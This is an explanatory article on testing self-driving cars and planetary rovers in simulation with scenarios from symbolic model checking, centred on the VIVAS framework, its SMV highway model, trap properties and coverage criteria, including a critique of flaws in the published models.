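# Testing autonomous systems in simulation with scenarios generated by symbolic model checking

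## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Scenario generation by symbolic model checking is a way to test autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and planetary rovers, in simulation. Engineers write a small formal model of the system and its surroundings and list the situations in which they want to observe the system. A model checker, a program that searches the model's behaviours, finds an example of each situation to use as a test. Other software turns each example into inputs for a detailed simulator, runs the real control software there and checks the recording against formally stated requirements. The method does not prove the system safe, and it proves nothing about the neural networks inside it.

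The most fully published version is VIVAS (Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems), a framework that the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) and the companies Solenix and Trasys built for the European Space Agency (ESA). Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification captures what people wanted. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, describes them as doing "things right" and doing "the right things", respectively. By these definitions, the automatic part of VIVAS is verification. A computer can check a run against the rule "never hit the car ahead", but people have to decide whether that is the rule they need.

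### Why proof and hand-written tests both fall short

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In a car or an aircraft, it is often a deep neural network that estimates where things are from camera images. Proving such a network correct would first require defining what "correct" means for every possible image, and nobody has a workable definition of a lane marking in terms of pixels.

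Requirements on the whole system are much easier to state. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an aircraft that steers itself by camera and must never leave the taxiway. Proving that it never will requires a mathematical description of the network, the camera, and the light and weather conditions. The network can have billions of parameters, and the images depend on the aircraft's position in ways that are hard to write down. Some researchers obtain proofs by replacing the perception component with a simpler model, such as a table of how often the network errs on a representative set of images, but these proofs are only as reliable as the model.

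A system-level simulator, a program that computes the whole system together with its surroundings, removes the need for that description. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, computes the physics of every vehicle, renders the scene and feeds simulated camera and laser-scanner data to the driving software, including its network. Ničković (2026) points out in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* that exhaustive trials on real roads would be costly, impractical and dangerous. Much of this work therefore now happens in simulators. But each run shows only one behaviour, and no number of runs without a failure guarantees that the next will also be free of failures. A model checker cannot search CARLA exhaustively either, because it would need the renderer, the physics engine and the network expressed as logical formulas.

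So testers have to choose their runs. Traditionally, an engineer writes a script of inputs and expected outputs, and the test fails if the actual outputs differ. ESA's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems*, the agency's catalogue entry for the VIVAS project, contrasts a traditional system, "in which input A should provide expected results B", with an adaptive one that needs other acceptance criteria. Pecheur describes three further difficulties. An autonomous controller chooses its own responses, so testers have trouble steering it into the situation they want to test. The number of combinations of events and configurations grows exponentially with the size of the system. Where parts of the software run concurrently, the same inputs can lead to different executions, so a system that passes a test once may still fail in the same scenario.

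NASA ran into this last problem on 17 May 1999, when an AI controller called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space One probe after a year of extensive testing. Within hours it deadlocked, with parts of the program stuck waiting on one another. The cause was an unlikely coincidence of timing between two threads, which had never come up in testing. Operators reactivated the controller two days later, and it met all its objectives.

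A form of this problem also arises in driving. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, note that earlier validation of driving agents in CARLA relied on a few hand-made scenarios. In an example from *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), cars can reach an intersection in different numbers and at different times, and a fixed set of scenarios does not explore that variety. Randomly generated traffic varies more, but it may never produce the situation to which a given rule applies.

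### States, transitions and temporal logic

VIVAS uses a model checker to choose the details of situations, so it needs a model that the checker can search. This model is a transition system, which consists of variables, the states in which a run may start, and a rule for which state may follow which. A state gives every variable a value, such as lane 1 and a speed of 5 metres per second. For a car on a three-lane road, the rule might let the lane number stay the same or change by one at each step, and let the speed rise or fall within the limits of the engine and the brakes. A run is any sequence of states that begins in an allowed starting state and follows the rule throughout.

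The model checker is called symbolic because it manipulates logical formulas, each describing a whole set of states, rather than visiting states one at a time as an older kind does. Positions and speeds are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states and a checker could never visit them all.

Requirements on runs need a language with time in it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about the future to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬). Three of them are enough to begin with:

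- F, at some time: F(goal) holds if the car reaches its destination sooner or later.
- G, always: G(¬crash) holds if the car never crashes.
- X, at the next step: X(braking) holds if the car is braking one step from now.

The operators can be nested. For example, F(p ∧ X(F(q))) means that p happens at some time and q at some later time. Without the X, q could happen at the same time as p, because F includes the present moment.

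A model checker takes a transition system and a formula and tries to decide whether every run of the system satisfies the formula. York University's lecture slides *Model Checking* list three possible outcomes: yes, no with an error trace, or no answer because the checker ran out of memory. The error trace, or counterexample, lists the states of a run of the model in which the formula fails. Engineers value counterexamples for debugging, and Pecheur reports that some call model checking a falsification method for this reason. A "yes" applies only to the model, which may omit the detail that goes wrong in the real system, whereas a counterexample is a specific sequence of events that engineers can examine. Scenario generation uses model checking to obtain these counterexamples.

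### One pass through the loop

In an example cut-in scenario, the system under test drives one vehicle, called the ego. Another car comes up from behind in the lane to the left, passes the ego, and moves in front of it.

The engineers begin with the symbolic model. In the CARLA study, it represents three vehicles on a straight stretch of highway and advances in one-second steps. Its ego vehicle is a crude approximation with no neural network. It cruises, brakes for obstacles and has perfect knowledge of its surroundings.

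Next they state the abstract scenario, the situation they want, as predicates of the model. Let "behind" be true when the other car is behind the ego in the left-hand lane, and "front" when it is in front of the ego in the ego's own lane. The cut-in is then F(behind ∧ X(F(front))). A model checker looks for violations, so VIVAS gives it the opposite claim:

¬F(behind ∧ X(F(front)))

A trap property is an assertion that a situation, such as another car cutting in, can never occur. If the model permits a cut-in, the assertion is false, and the counterexample is a run in which the other car cuts in, called the witness trace. In one such trace, the ego car could hold 5 metres per second while the other car starts 14 metres back at 10 metres per second. The other car draws level just before the third second, is 11 metres ahead after the fifth, and changes lane during the sixth. The checker finds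 speeds and timings that satisfy all the constraints, so nobody has to script the manoeuvre. If it finds none, either the model rules the situation out or the search has run out of time or memory. In VIVAS, the search is bounded and looks only for counterexamples up to a certain length.

A witness trace lacks much of what a simulator needs, so the next program in the chain adds it. The program translates the other car's states into driving commands, such as holding a speed for a given number of metres, changing lane to the right, or standing still for a second. It also fills in details that the model left vague or omitted. For example, if the model specifies only "dusk", the program picks a clock time from a range. The result is a concrete scenario, which is a complete set of simulator inputs. One witness trace can yield many concrete scenarios. They leave out the ego's moves from the witness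 trace and give it only a starting point and a destination. The software under test decides how the ego drives between them.

The test depends on that freedom, but it also means that the planned situation may not occur. If the real driving software goes faster than the ego did in the symbolic model, the other car can follow its commands exactly and still end up beside the ego instead of ahead of it. VIVAS therefore generates a runtime monitor from the temporal properties. This program checks the simulation trace, the recorded sequence of states from the run, to determine whether the system met its requirements, here F(goal) and G(¬crash), and whether the cut-in took place, which is called scenario compliance. For the second check, a mapping turns simulator coordinates back into predicates such as "behind" and "front". In Goyal and colleagues' example of a cut-in, the other car is behind on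 the left at 20 seconds and in front at 32, so the scenario counts as having happened. A crash in a run without a cut-in is still included in the results, but it is not evidence about cut-ins.

The loop ends with a coverage report. Abstract coverage is the share of the chosen abstract scenarios for which the model checker found a witness trace, and concrete coverage is the share that happened in at least one simulator run. If engineers choose ten scenarios, get witness traces for nine and see six of those happen, abstract coverage is 90% and concrete coverage is 60%. The gap suggests that the symbolic model, or the translation from it, does not match the simulator well.

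VIVAS can choose tests for a sophisticated driving agent using a simple model of it, because the verdict comes from the simulator run. The monitor depends on the formal properties and the model of the environment, but not on the model of the ego, which Goyal and colleagues regard as one of the key aspects of the framework. A wrong guess about how the ego drives can waste a run, but it does not turn a crash into a pass. A proof would need a conservative model, one that contains every behaviour the real software is capable of, and that is extremely hard to ensure for a component built on machine learning. Because the exhaustive part of the search does not cover the network, an agent that passes every generated run may still crash in other runs.

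### From NASA's autonomy software to VIVAS

Around 2000, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were applying model checking to autonomy software. A team there had used the model checker Spin on the core of Remote Agent's executive, the part that carries out plans, and found five concurrency bugs. Building a model small enough to check from the program's source code took about a month and a half of work, and the checking took less than a week. The deadlock in flight came from a bug in another part of the executive, identical to one of the five the team had found two years before.

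Modelling evidently took the most work. Pecheur expected that modelling a complete application, with its reasoning engine and all its data, would be arduous and error-prone, and proposed "analytic testing", halfway between testing and model checking. The real engine would run in a simulated environment, while a search algorithm like those in model checkers selected which fault or ordering of events to try next. Lucent's VeriSoft tool already applied this principle to C programs.

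By 2004 the proposal had become a tool. In *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, Lindsey and Pecheur ran NASA's fault-diagnosis program Livingstone against a simulated propulsion system. They trace the principle to Godefroid's work on VeriSoft. Their tool saved the state before each step so that it could return there and try a different command or fault. A script from the user limited the possibilities, which was essential because the propulsion model had on the order of 10<sup>55</sup> states. Since the tool ran the real program, they didn't need a separate verification model and didn't have to check whether each reported error was really a modelling mistake. However, the approach works best on software that can stop, save its state and go back. VIVAS treats the simulator as a black box that takes inputs and returns a trace, and searches the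 symbolic model beforehand. It therefore needs a separate model, with the risk that the model doesn't match the system.

According to FBK's *VIVAS* project page, the project ran from 1 May 2022 to 30 April 2023. ESA's technical centre ESTEC funded it, Solenix was the lead contractor, and FBK was in charge of the framework, the scenario generation and the checking of runs. Solenix's *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023) says the work continued into June. The demonstration used a planetary rover in the 3DROV simulator, with test cases for estimating the resources that the rover's activities consume and for spotting novel objects in its images. Solenix presents the method as a complement to the checks that developers make on a model by itself during training, because VIVAS tests the model together with the other subsystems and the disturbances they cause.

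Goyal, Griggio and colleagues applied the method to driving the same year. In *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), they connected VIVAS to CARLA and tested a single AI driving agent on a highway. In their 2025 paper, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta extended the experiment to four agents and four kinds of weather, and described the symbolic model in detail.

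## Writing the symbolic model

According to Goyal and colleagues, VIVAS needs a model of the environment, an approximate model of the autonomous system, and the formal properties that the system should satisfy before the model checker can start. In the highway study, the environment is the road and the two other cars, the autonomous system is the ego, and the properties are F(goal) and G(¬crash). The properties take two lines, so nearly all the writing goes into the two models, which together form the transition system that the checker searches.

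According to ESA's final presentation of the project, from July 2023, every use case needs its own symbolic model, which a domain expert typically writes, possibly with help from an expert in formal verification. The highway model required knowledge of how hard a car can brake, as well as enough knowledge of what solvers can handle to decide to leave out steering.

Goyal and colleagues wrote the model in SMV, the input language of the model checker nuXmv. An SMV file consists of declarations and constraints. INIT constraints limit the starting states, TRANS constraints limit the steps from one state to the next, and INVAR constraints must hold in every state. Programmers can easily misread these constraints as instructions. The checker may choose any value that the constraints leave open, and the model excludes any state that violates an INVAR constraint.

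### The highway in one-second steps

The road has three lanes, and all three vehicles drive in the same direction. They start side by side at a standstill, with the ego in the middle lane and one other car on each side. Each vehicle's distance along the road is a real number, and its lane is a whole number. The module Car describes what any vehicle can do. The module Ego adds the driving rules of the system under test, and the module main puts the ego and the two other cars on the road.

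Each transition lasts one second. If x is a car's position in metres, v its speed and a its acceleration, the next speed and position are:

v′ = max(v + a, 0)

x′ = x + (v + v′)/2

The second line moves the car at its average speed over that second. The checker picks a new acceleration for the other cars at every step. A car that accelerates as hard as the model allows reaches 5.6 m/s after one second and 11.2 m/s after two, by which time it has covered 11.2 metres.

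| Constant | Value | Role in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1 s | Duration of each transition |
| Braking limit | −4.6 m/s² | Strongest braking of any vehicle |
| Acceleration limit | 5.6 m/s² | Strongest acceleration of any vehicle |
| Maximum speed | 12 m/s | Limit for any vehicle |
| Cruise speed | 5 m/s | Speed the ego tries to hold |
| Safe distance | 7 m | Two vehicles in the same lane are always further apart than this |
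| Lane-change interval | 6 steps | Wait before the same car may change lane again |

The one-second step keeps traces short. A ten-second manoeuvre takes ten transitions, whereas a step of a tenth of a second would need a hundred, and the checker's task grows with every transition. Goyal and colleagues found one second adequate, but noted that a shorter step would make the scenarios more precise. With a one-second step, the model contains nothing between two whole seconds. A car at 12 m/s can be in the next lane with its centre 1 metre ahead of the ego's, and a second later be 7.4 metres ahead in the ego's own lane. Real cars might well touch during that manoeuvre, but the model has no intermediate state that could show the contact.

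Lane changes also take a single step. The car holds its speed but covers 5% less road, so at 10 m/s it advances 9.5 metres instead of 10. The reduction accounts for the car's sideways movement, which the model cannot compute because its lanes have no width. Goyal and colleagues chose the figure heuristically. If lanes were 3.5 metres wide, a car that crossed one in a second at 11 m/s would lose about 5% of its forward distance, but a car at 5 m/s would lose almost 30%. The printed constraints also do not prevent a stationary car from moving sideways into another lane.

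After each lane change, a six-step countdown blocks the next one, because the simulated cars could not realistically change lanes in quicker succession. As a result, no trace contains a driver who swerves out and straight back. In the 2023 version of the model, Goyal and colleagues limited a car's speed, acceleration and braking during a lane change, whereas the later version sets the acceleration to zero.

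Most of these shortcuts keep the constraints linear. A linear constraint only adds variables together or multiplies them by fixed numbers, and solvers can handle large sets of such constraints. Steering would introduce non-linear constraints, because a car's sideways speed is its speed multiplied by the sine of its heading, and both vary. Goyal and colleagues considered a continuous sideways position with more detailed vehicle dynamics but decided against it, since the non-linear constraints would have slowed the checker significantly. Some non-linear terms remain, because the ego's braking distance depends on the square of its speed. In the 2023 study, a search took less than 10 seconds on average, while setting up and simulating a scenario took about three minutes, so the model could probably have been somewhat finer.

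The model's speeds are low for a highway, with a maximum of 12 m/s (43 km/h) and an ego cruise speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h). Goyal and colleagues chose the cruise speed to match the four driving agents they tested, none of which goes faster than 5 m/s. This keeps the planned positions close to the agents' actual ones and leaves the other cars fast enough to overtake. But it also means the tests cover only slow driving. At the model's braking limit, a car needs 2.7 metres to stop from 5 m/s and 98 metres from 30 m/s.

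According to a comment in the code, the limits on acceleration and braking are averages "eyeballed" from the literature, because the agents came without data on their vehicles' dynamics. The limits rule out manoeuvres that no car could perform, though CARLA's vehicles exceed both limits.

### An ego that never brakes

The Ego module assumes perfect perception. It compares the time the ego needs to stop, v/4.6, with the time it would take to reach a car ahead in its lane at its present speed, d/v, where v is the ego's speed and d is the distance to that car. The ego brakes as hard as it can when d/v ≤ v/4.6, which is the same as d ≤ v²/4.6. Otherwise it accelerates to 5 m/s and holds that speed. A separate INVAR line keeps it in the middle lane.

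The ego never exceeds 5 m/s, and at that speed the braking threshold, v²/4.6, is about 5.4 metres. But an INVAR line in the main module requires any two vehicles in the same lane to be more than 7 metres apart, so no state of the model has a car close enough to trigger the braking rule. The threshold would exceed 7 metres only at speeds above 5.7 m/s.

On this reading of the printed excerpt, the braking rule never applies. The ego reaches 5 m/s in the first second and holds that speed for the rest of every trace, so deleting the rule would not change the model's runs. Goyal and colleagues, however, describe the ego as braking when necessary to avoid collisions. Their 2023 paper prints the same threshold and 7-metre rule. The full code, which they offer for download, could still differ. The excerpt is evidently not a literal copy of a working file, because the lines that set the starting positions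 use variable names that the rest of the excerpt does not declare.

Goyal and colleagues added the 7-metre rule to the model to ensure that every witness trace is free of collisions. Without it, the checker could return a trace in which another car rams the ego, and testers would learn little about the driving software from a crash in that test.

An invariant removes unsafe states regardless of who caused them, so in this model the other cars alone have to avoid them. Suppose another car moves into the ego's lane and, a few seconds later, is standing still 9 metres ahead. A human driver would brake, but the ego in the model covers 5 metres in the next second. The other car covers at most 2.8, so the gap would shrink to 6.8 metres or less. The other car cannot leave the lane yet because its countdown is still running. No next state satisfies all the constraints, so the run cannot continue.

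As a result, the planned traffic moves around the ego without ever forcing it to react. Suppose CARLA reproduced a witness trace exactly and the software under test drove blind at 5 m/s. At every whole second, any car in its lane would be more than 7 metres away, so the software would reach the end of the trace without a collision unless two cars touched between those seconds.

The tests become dangerous later, because the simulation differs from the trace. The real agents do not hold exactly 5 m/s, and a car may still be in the way after its trace has ended. In a third of the runs, Goyal and colleagues also moved the other cars' starting points back by 4 metres to compensate for differences in vehicle dynamics. That shift alone could reduce a planned distance between two cars' centres from just over 7 metres to just over 3, which is less than the length of a car. Interfuser, one of the four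 agents, crashed more often in those runs, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to the other cars cutting in closer.

The crashes are still real failures in the simulator, but the checker did not search for the emergencies that led to them. To make it search for them, an engineer would have to change the model. For instance, if the ego started braking at 15 metres, it could stop behind a stationary car with just over 7 metres to spare. It would also need a rule to stay stopped, because the printed condition applies only while the ego is moving, so a stopped ego would set off again at once.

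### How wrong each model can be

A proof about a real driving agent needs a conservative model, also called an over-approximation, which must include every behaviour of the agent and may include others. An ego that never brakes cannot support such a proof, because every usable driving agent brakes sometimes.

VIVAS can tolerate this because its verdicts come from the simulator, but a wrong ego model still reduces coverage. If the model contains behaviour that the real agent never shows, the checker can build a witness trace around that behaviour, and the run is wasted because the situation does not occur in the simulator. If the model lacks behaviour that the real agent does show, the checker never generates situations that depend on it, such as a car cutting in while the ego is slowing down for another, and these are tested only by chance. A more detailed ego model therefore helps by directing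 the tests towards situations that the agent will actually get into.

Errors in the environment model are more serious. This model defines the traffic the engineers assume, and the results apply only to that traffic. If it has no motorcycles riding between lanes, no test includes one. The coverage figures will not reveal the omission, because engineers choose the scenarios from what the model can express. A model that allows too much is also a problem, because some tests then contain crashes that no driver could have avoided.

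In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta of FBK measured how often their simulated traffic violated their assumptions. They wrote the assumptions as separate formulas and monitored them in 288 CARLA runs with the Interfuser agent. One formula requires that if the ego brakes while it has room to stop, it still has room to stop at the next step. It failed in 10 runs. Another rules out going from ample room to too little in one step, and it failed in 146 runs. In both cases, other cars had cut in unsafely.

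The same runs contained 62 crashes, and in 61 of them the ego never had room to stop during the dangerous stretch just before the collision. That figure is based on the model's braking limit of 4.6 m/s². CARLA's cars can brake much harder, so more of the crashes may have been avoidable. The agent was also at fault, since in 57 of the crashes it failed to brake at some moment when a car was dangerously close ahead. But the environment model did not guarantee that crashes were avoidable, so the count doesn't show that a better driver would have prevented all 62.

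In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, König, Heinzemann and colleagues built an environment model to check the behaviour planner of a highway pilot by Bosch and Cariad, the component that decides when to accelerate, brake or change lane. They also wrote their model in SMV, with three lanes and one-second steps. A lane change has two stages, signalling and crossing. The checker sets how long each lasts, and a car may abandon the change and return to its lane. The model excludes only traffic in which the ego could not avoid a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². Other cars can therefore come close enough to require braking, and the checker produces a counterexample if the planner fails to brake.

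They also obtain their model of the ego differently. A program extracts it from each new version of the planner's C++ code, because they check the model itself. The method found relevant errors in intermediate versions of the planner. It works because the planner's decisions are written out in code, whereas a neural network contains no such readable logic to extract. VIVAS needs only a rough ego model, so its users can write one by hand and keep it when the network changes, as long as constants such as the cruise speed still fit.

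### The rover's four modules

The symbolic model of the Mars rover has four modules: environment, planner, estimator and scenario. It separates the planning software from the learned component, whereas the highway model treats the whole driving agent as one simple driver. In the simulated rover, the planner turns goals, such as collecting a sample, into a sequence of activities. The estimator predicts how long the electronics that drive the motors will take to warm up, given the rover's location, the season and the time of day. Goyal and colleagues explain that VIVAS models represent a learned component only as an approximate mapping from inputs to outputs.

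The rover model is also coarser. In ESA's presentation, the rover moves over a grid of square cells, each 3 metres across, so its position is the name of a cell, whereas a highway car's position is a real number. A short list of possible positions should make the model easy to search, but the program that produces the concrete scenarios then has more to do. The highway traces already contain speeds and distances in metres. For the rover, the program has to fix the grid to a place on the simulator's terrain and supply physical values that the model lacks. In an example from ESA, the model gives only a discrete position in orbit, and the program has to generate curves of temperature and energy flux from it.

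### Language models as authors

Few domain experts know SMV, so a language model that could write it would help them. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) tested a related skill. They asked language models to write an SMV module satisfying each of 433 LTL specifications from a competition for synthesis tools, which are programs that construct a system directly from its specification. OpenAI's GPT-5 had one attempt per specification, and 229 of its modules passed the check in nuXmv. It reached its output limit in 72 cases. Another 51 modules had syntax errors, 40 violated the specification, and nuXmv timed out on 41. Qwen 2.5 Coder, a much smaller open model, solved 50, although it could keep trying for ten minutes on each specification.

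All the GPT-5 attempts in SMV cost about $40. Newer models probably do better. When Egolf and colleagues asked for the same systems in AIGER, a low-level format for logic circuits, GPT-5 solved only 150.

These models were simpler than the highway model. Egolf and colleagues allowed only true-or-false variables, had the language models write each variable's next value explicitly, and forbade INIT and TRANS sections. The highway model relies on both sections and on real numbers. Egolf and colleagues also had a formal specification to check each generated model against. Nobody has such a specification for highway traffic, so a generated model could pass every syntax check and still describe the traffic incorrectly.

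Some errors can be detected without a specification. Egolf and colleagues ran nuXmv with an option that requires every state to have a successor, because a module that gets stuck can satisfy a formula trivially. A similar check could find dead ends in a traffic model, such as the one behind the stationary car. Trap properties can also test the model. For example, an engineer could have the checker test the claim that the ego never brakes, G(¬braking). In a sound model, the checker would find a counterexample in which the ego brakes for a car ahead, but it would find none in the printed highway model.

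## Deciding what to cover

The symbolic model permits infinitely many runs, so engineers have to specify which kinds they want. They do this with a coverage criterion, a rule that produces a list of abstract scenarios. The criterion determines how many searches the model checker makes, and every coverage percentage is a percentage of the scenarios on that list.

In VIVAS, engineers build the list of scenarios from constraints. Goyal and colleagues define a constraint as a list of predicates and a type, which determines when the chosen predicate must hold. An initial constraint applies at the start of the run and a final constraint at its end. An intermediate constraint must hold at some point during the run, and intermediate-ordered constraints must hold one after another in the given order. VIVAS takes one predicate from each constraint's list, and each possible combination is one abstract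 scenario. If an engineer allows two starting lanes for another car, three positions it may pass through and two final lanes, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 abstract scenarios.

ESA's presentation describes the space to cover as an N-dimensional domain with one abstract test per point. One of the rover campaigns combined two routes, three times of day, six positions for an unusual object and three types of object, for a total of 108 scenarios. Solenix also mentions two broader criteria, one relating the scenarios to the set of properties and the other relating the properties to the symbolic model. The highway study instead uses a list of "interesting situations" that its engineers chose for driving.

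### Eight cells, two cars, 4,096 scenarios

On the highway, the predicates describe where the other cars are relative to the ego. Goyal and colleagues place a grid of three by three cells around the ego and number the eight outer cells:

| | Left lane | Ego's lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Beside | 4 | ego | 5 |
| Behind | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each of the two other cars can be in any of the eight cells, and two cars may share a cell, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 configurations. An abstract scenario is an ordered pair of configurations, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scenarios. The cars must reach the first configuration and, at some later step, the second. The trap property is the negation of this requirement. In 64 of the scenarios, both configurations are the same, so a run meets the requirement if the cars reach that configuration and just stay in their cells for another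 second.

Goyal and colleagues kept 144 of the 4,096, or 3.5%. They print two in full. In the first, both cars are directly ahead of the ego, and later both are on its left, one behind and one beside it. In the second, one car is ahead of the ego on the left and the other is beside it on the right, and later both are directly ahead.

Neither paper lists the remaining 142 or gives a rule for reconstructing them. In their 2023 paper, Goyal and colleagues say only that they selected various combinations of interest. The 2025 paper adds one sentence, which says they considered "breaking the symmetry" in the other cars' positions.

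Symmetry cannot account for the whole reduction. The model has one exact symmetry. Swapping left and right, along with the names of the two other cars, turns every run into another valid run, because those cars obey identical rules and start on opposite sides of the ego. Keeping one scenario from each mirrored pair leaves 2,080. If engineers also treat scenarios as equivalent when only the sides or only the names are swapped, 1,060 remain. Reaching 144 must therefore have involved discarding more than 900 scenarios for other reasons. Since 144 is 12 × 12, it would fit a shortlist of twelve configurations for each of the two moments, but the papers do not confirm this.

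Readers can probably recover the list from the software. The downloadable code for Goyal and colleagues' 2023 study starts the whole loop from a configuration file, and in VIVAS such files define the space of tests. But readers who have only the papers cannot check the choice of scenarios.

Goyal and colleagues had to reduce the number of scenarios. They ran each abstract scenario 12 times per driving agent, varying the weather and starting positions, and a run took 5 to 10 minutes on average. At that rate, running 144 scenarios takes one machine 6 to 12 days per agent, and running all 4,096 would take 170 to 340 days.

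### Where a cell begins and ends

A cell needs boundaries in metres before the model checker can use it. Let d be the other car's position along the road minus the ego's, so that d is positive when the other car is ahead. The 2023 study used fixed boundaries. The 2025 study moved the boundaries ahead of the ego according to its braking distance b, the distance it needs to stop from speed v at the model's braking limit:

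b = v² / (2 × 4.6)

At 5 m/s, b is 2.7 metres. Goyal and colleagues print the formulas for cells 1, 4 and 8, which give these ranges of d in the symbolic model:

| Cell | 2023 (m) | 2025 (m) | 2025, ego at 5 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ahead on the left | 7 to 21 | b + 7 to b + 21 | 9.7 to 23.7 |
| 4, beside on the left | −7 to 7 | −7 to b + 7 | −7 to 9.7 |
| 8, behind on the right | −21 to −7 | −21 to −7 | −21 to −7 |

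The 7 metres are the model's safe distance, and the 21 metres are three times that. The printed formula for b divides by twice the braking constant, which the code defines as −4.6, so a literal reimplementation gives a negative distance.

Both studies use wider cells to check the simulator's recording than they use in the symbolic model. The 2023 paper gives the wider cells, with cells 1 and 8 between 4 and 24 metres from the ego and cell 4 within 10 metres of it, and shortens each cell by 3 metres at each end for the symbolic model. The 2025 paper gives the narrower cells and adds 3 metres at each end for the check. The cells behind the ego are therefore the same in both studies. The margin lets a run count even if the cars slightly miss their planned positions. It also allows for vehicles being points in the model but boxes in the simulator.

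Goyal and colleagues introduced the moving boundaries to improve coverage by tying the criterion more closely to the ego's driving. In the symbolic model, the boundaries move only once, because the ego holds 5 m/s from the first second on, so b is zero in the starting state and 2.7 metres afterwards. They move more in the simulator, where the agents' speed fluctuates. When the ego speeds up from 4 to 6 m/s, the near edge of cell 1 shifts from 8.7 to 10.9 metres before the 3-metre margin, and it returns to 7 metres when the ego stops.

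To judge the effect of the new cells, Goyal and colleagues compared the two studies for the same agent, Interfuser, in clear weather at noon. In the second study, more scenarios happened in the simulator when the other cars started ahead of or behind the ego, but not when all three started level. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the cells, because the starting offset had also grown from 3.5 to 4 metres and the model had a new rule for speed during lane changes.

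The formulas suit slow driving. At 30 m/s, where b is 98 metres, cell 4 would stretch from 7 metres behind the ego to 105 metres ahead of it, so a car 100 metres ahead would count as "beside" the ego. Testers would have to draw the grid differently to use it at normal highway speeds.

The cells also leave a gap close to the ego. If cell 2 has the same boundaries as cell 1, which is likely but not printed, a car 8 metres ahead in the ego's own lane is in none of the eight cells at 5 m/s. Even with the 3-metre margin, the cell begins at 6.7 metres between the vehicles' centres. A car that cuts in with its centre 6 metres ahead has only about 2 metres between its rear bumper and the ego's front bumper, yet it does not count as in front when coverage is measured. Runs can pass through this gap, and some probably do, but no abstract scenario requires it. With the 2023 boundaries, cell 2 would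 begin exactly where the model's 7-metre rule allows a car to be.

### What a full score leaves out

A score of 100% gives no information about the 3,952 scenarios that the grid can express but the list omits. The list could in principle include them all for two other cars and two successive configurations, but the number of scenarios grows exponentially. With n other cars and k configurations, there are 8<sup>nk</sup> scenarios. Adding a third car or a third configuration raises the number from 4,096 to 262,144, and adding both raises it to more than 134 million.

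The grid also merges situations that a driver would find very different. Its predicates contain no speeds, so a gentle lane change and a violent one count as the same scenario if they connect the same cells. A car ahead that brakes sharply can stay in cell 2 throughout, so the grid doesn't distinguish this from steady driving, although sudden braking ahead is an obvious thing to test. A car 30 metres ahead is in no cell. The formula also doesn't restrict what happens between the two configurations, so one witness trace may contain a detour that another lacks.

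The coverage figure does not reflect these omissions, just as it does not reflect traffic missing from the environment model. If the engineers add a predicate for hard braking, coverage may well fall even though the tests have not changed. A test suite with high coverage of a coarse set of predicates can therefore be weaker than one with low coverage of a finer set, so percentages from different criteria should not be compared.

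The coverage figure is too strict in one respect, because it leaves out scenarios that a run covers by accident. Suppose a run was meant to end with a car directly ahead of the ego, but the car ended up beside it. That outcome may be another of the 4,096 scenarios, perhaps even one of the 144. Goyal and colleagues don't count it because they consider it hard in general to determine what else a run has covered. In the highway example, however, every scenario is a short formula over the same eight cells, so a monitor could check each recording against the whole list.

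### Parameter ranges and combinations

Other testers measure coverage by parameter values. They take one type of scenario, such as a cut-in, set a range for each parameter, such as speed or distance, and measure how much of those ranges their tests have used. The grid leaves these values out because its cells describe only which manoeuvres happen.

A coverage measure that considers each parameter separately can miss untested combinations. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) review coverage measures and note that a method by Weissensteiner and colleagues considers each continuous parameter individually. Suppose a cut-in has two parameters, the gap and the difference in speed, and testers divide each range into five intervals. Five runs can include every interval of both parameters and score 100% while leaving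 20 of the 25 combinations untested, possibly including a very short gap with a much slower car.

Combinatorial coverage is a compromise between testing each parameter value at least once and testing all combinations of values. A set of tests has k-wise coverage if every combination of values of any k parameters occurs in at least one test. The driving test framework Paracosm uses k-wise coverage for discrete parameters, such as the number of lanes. For continuous parameters, Paracosm measures how large a gap the samples leave in the range.

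The same approach works for the highway scenarios. Each has four parameters, the first and second cell of each car, and each parameter has eight possible values. Pairwise coverage (k = 2) needs at least 64 tests, because any two parameters have 64 combinations of values, and a standard construction achieves it with exactly 64. Goyal and colleagues used 144, more than twice as many. The pairwise set would include every move of a single car from one cell to another, such as the cut-in from cell 6 to cell 2, but only one in 64 of the complete two-car scenarios. Interfuser crashed in the printed scenario where both cars end up directly ahead of it. That scenario depends on the movements of both cars, so a pairwise set would include it only by chance.

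Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, measured how well combinatorial coverage finds faults. They tested an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, in a space of 152 trillion highway scenarios. They made 62 versions of the controller, each with one artificial error, and counted how many a set of scenarios exposed through safety-critical incidents. Sets with pairwise coverage, which contained 80 scenarios, exposed more errors than sets of 7 scenarios that included each value once. However, random sets of the same sizes exposed a similar median number of errors. Their results varied more from one set to the next, so the main benefit of combinatorial coverage was that testers could rely on a single set.

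That result should prompt caution about any coverage criterion, including the grid. Goyal and colleagues did not compare their 144 scenarios with 144 chosen at random from the 4,096, so nobody knows whether their selection finds more failures than random selection would. Artificial errors in a cruise control may also differ from the mistakes of a trained network.

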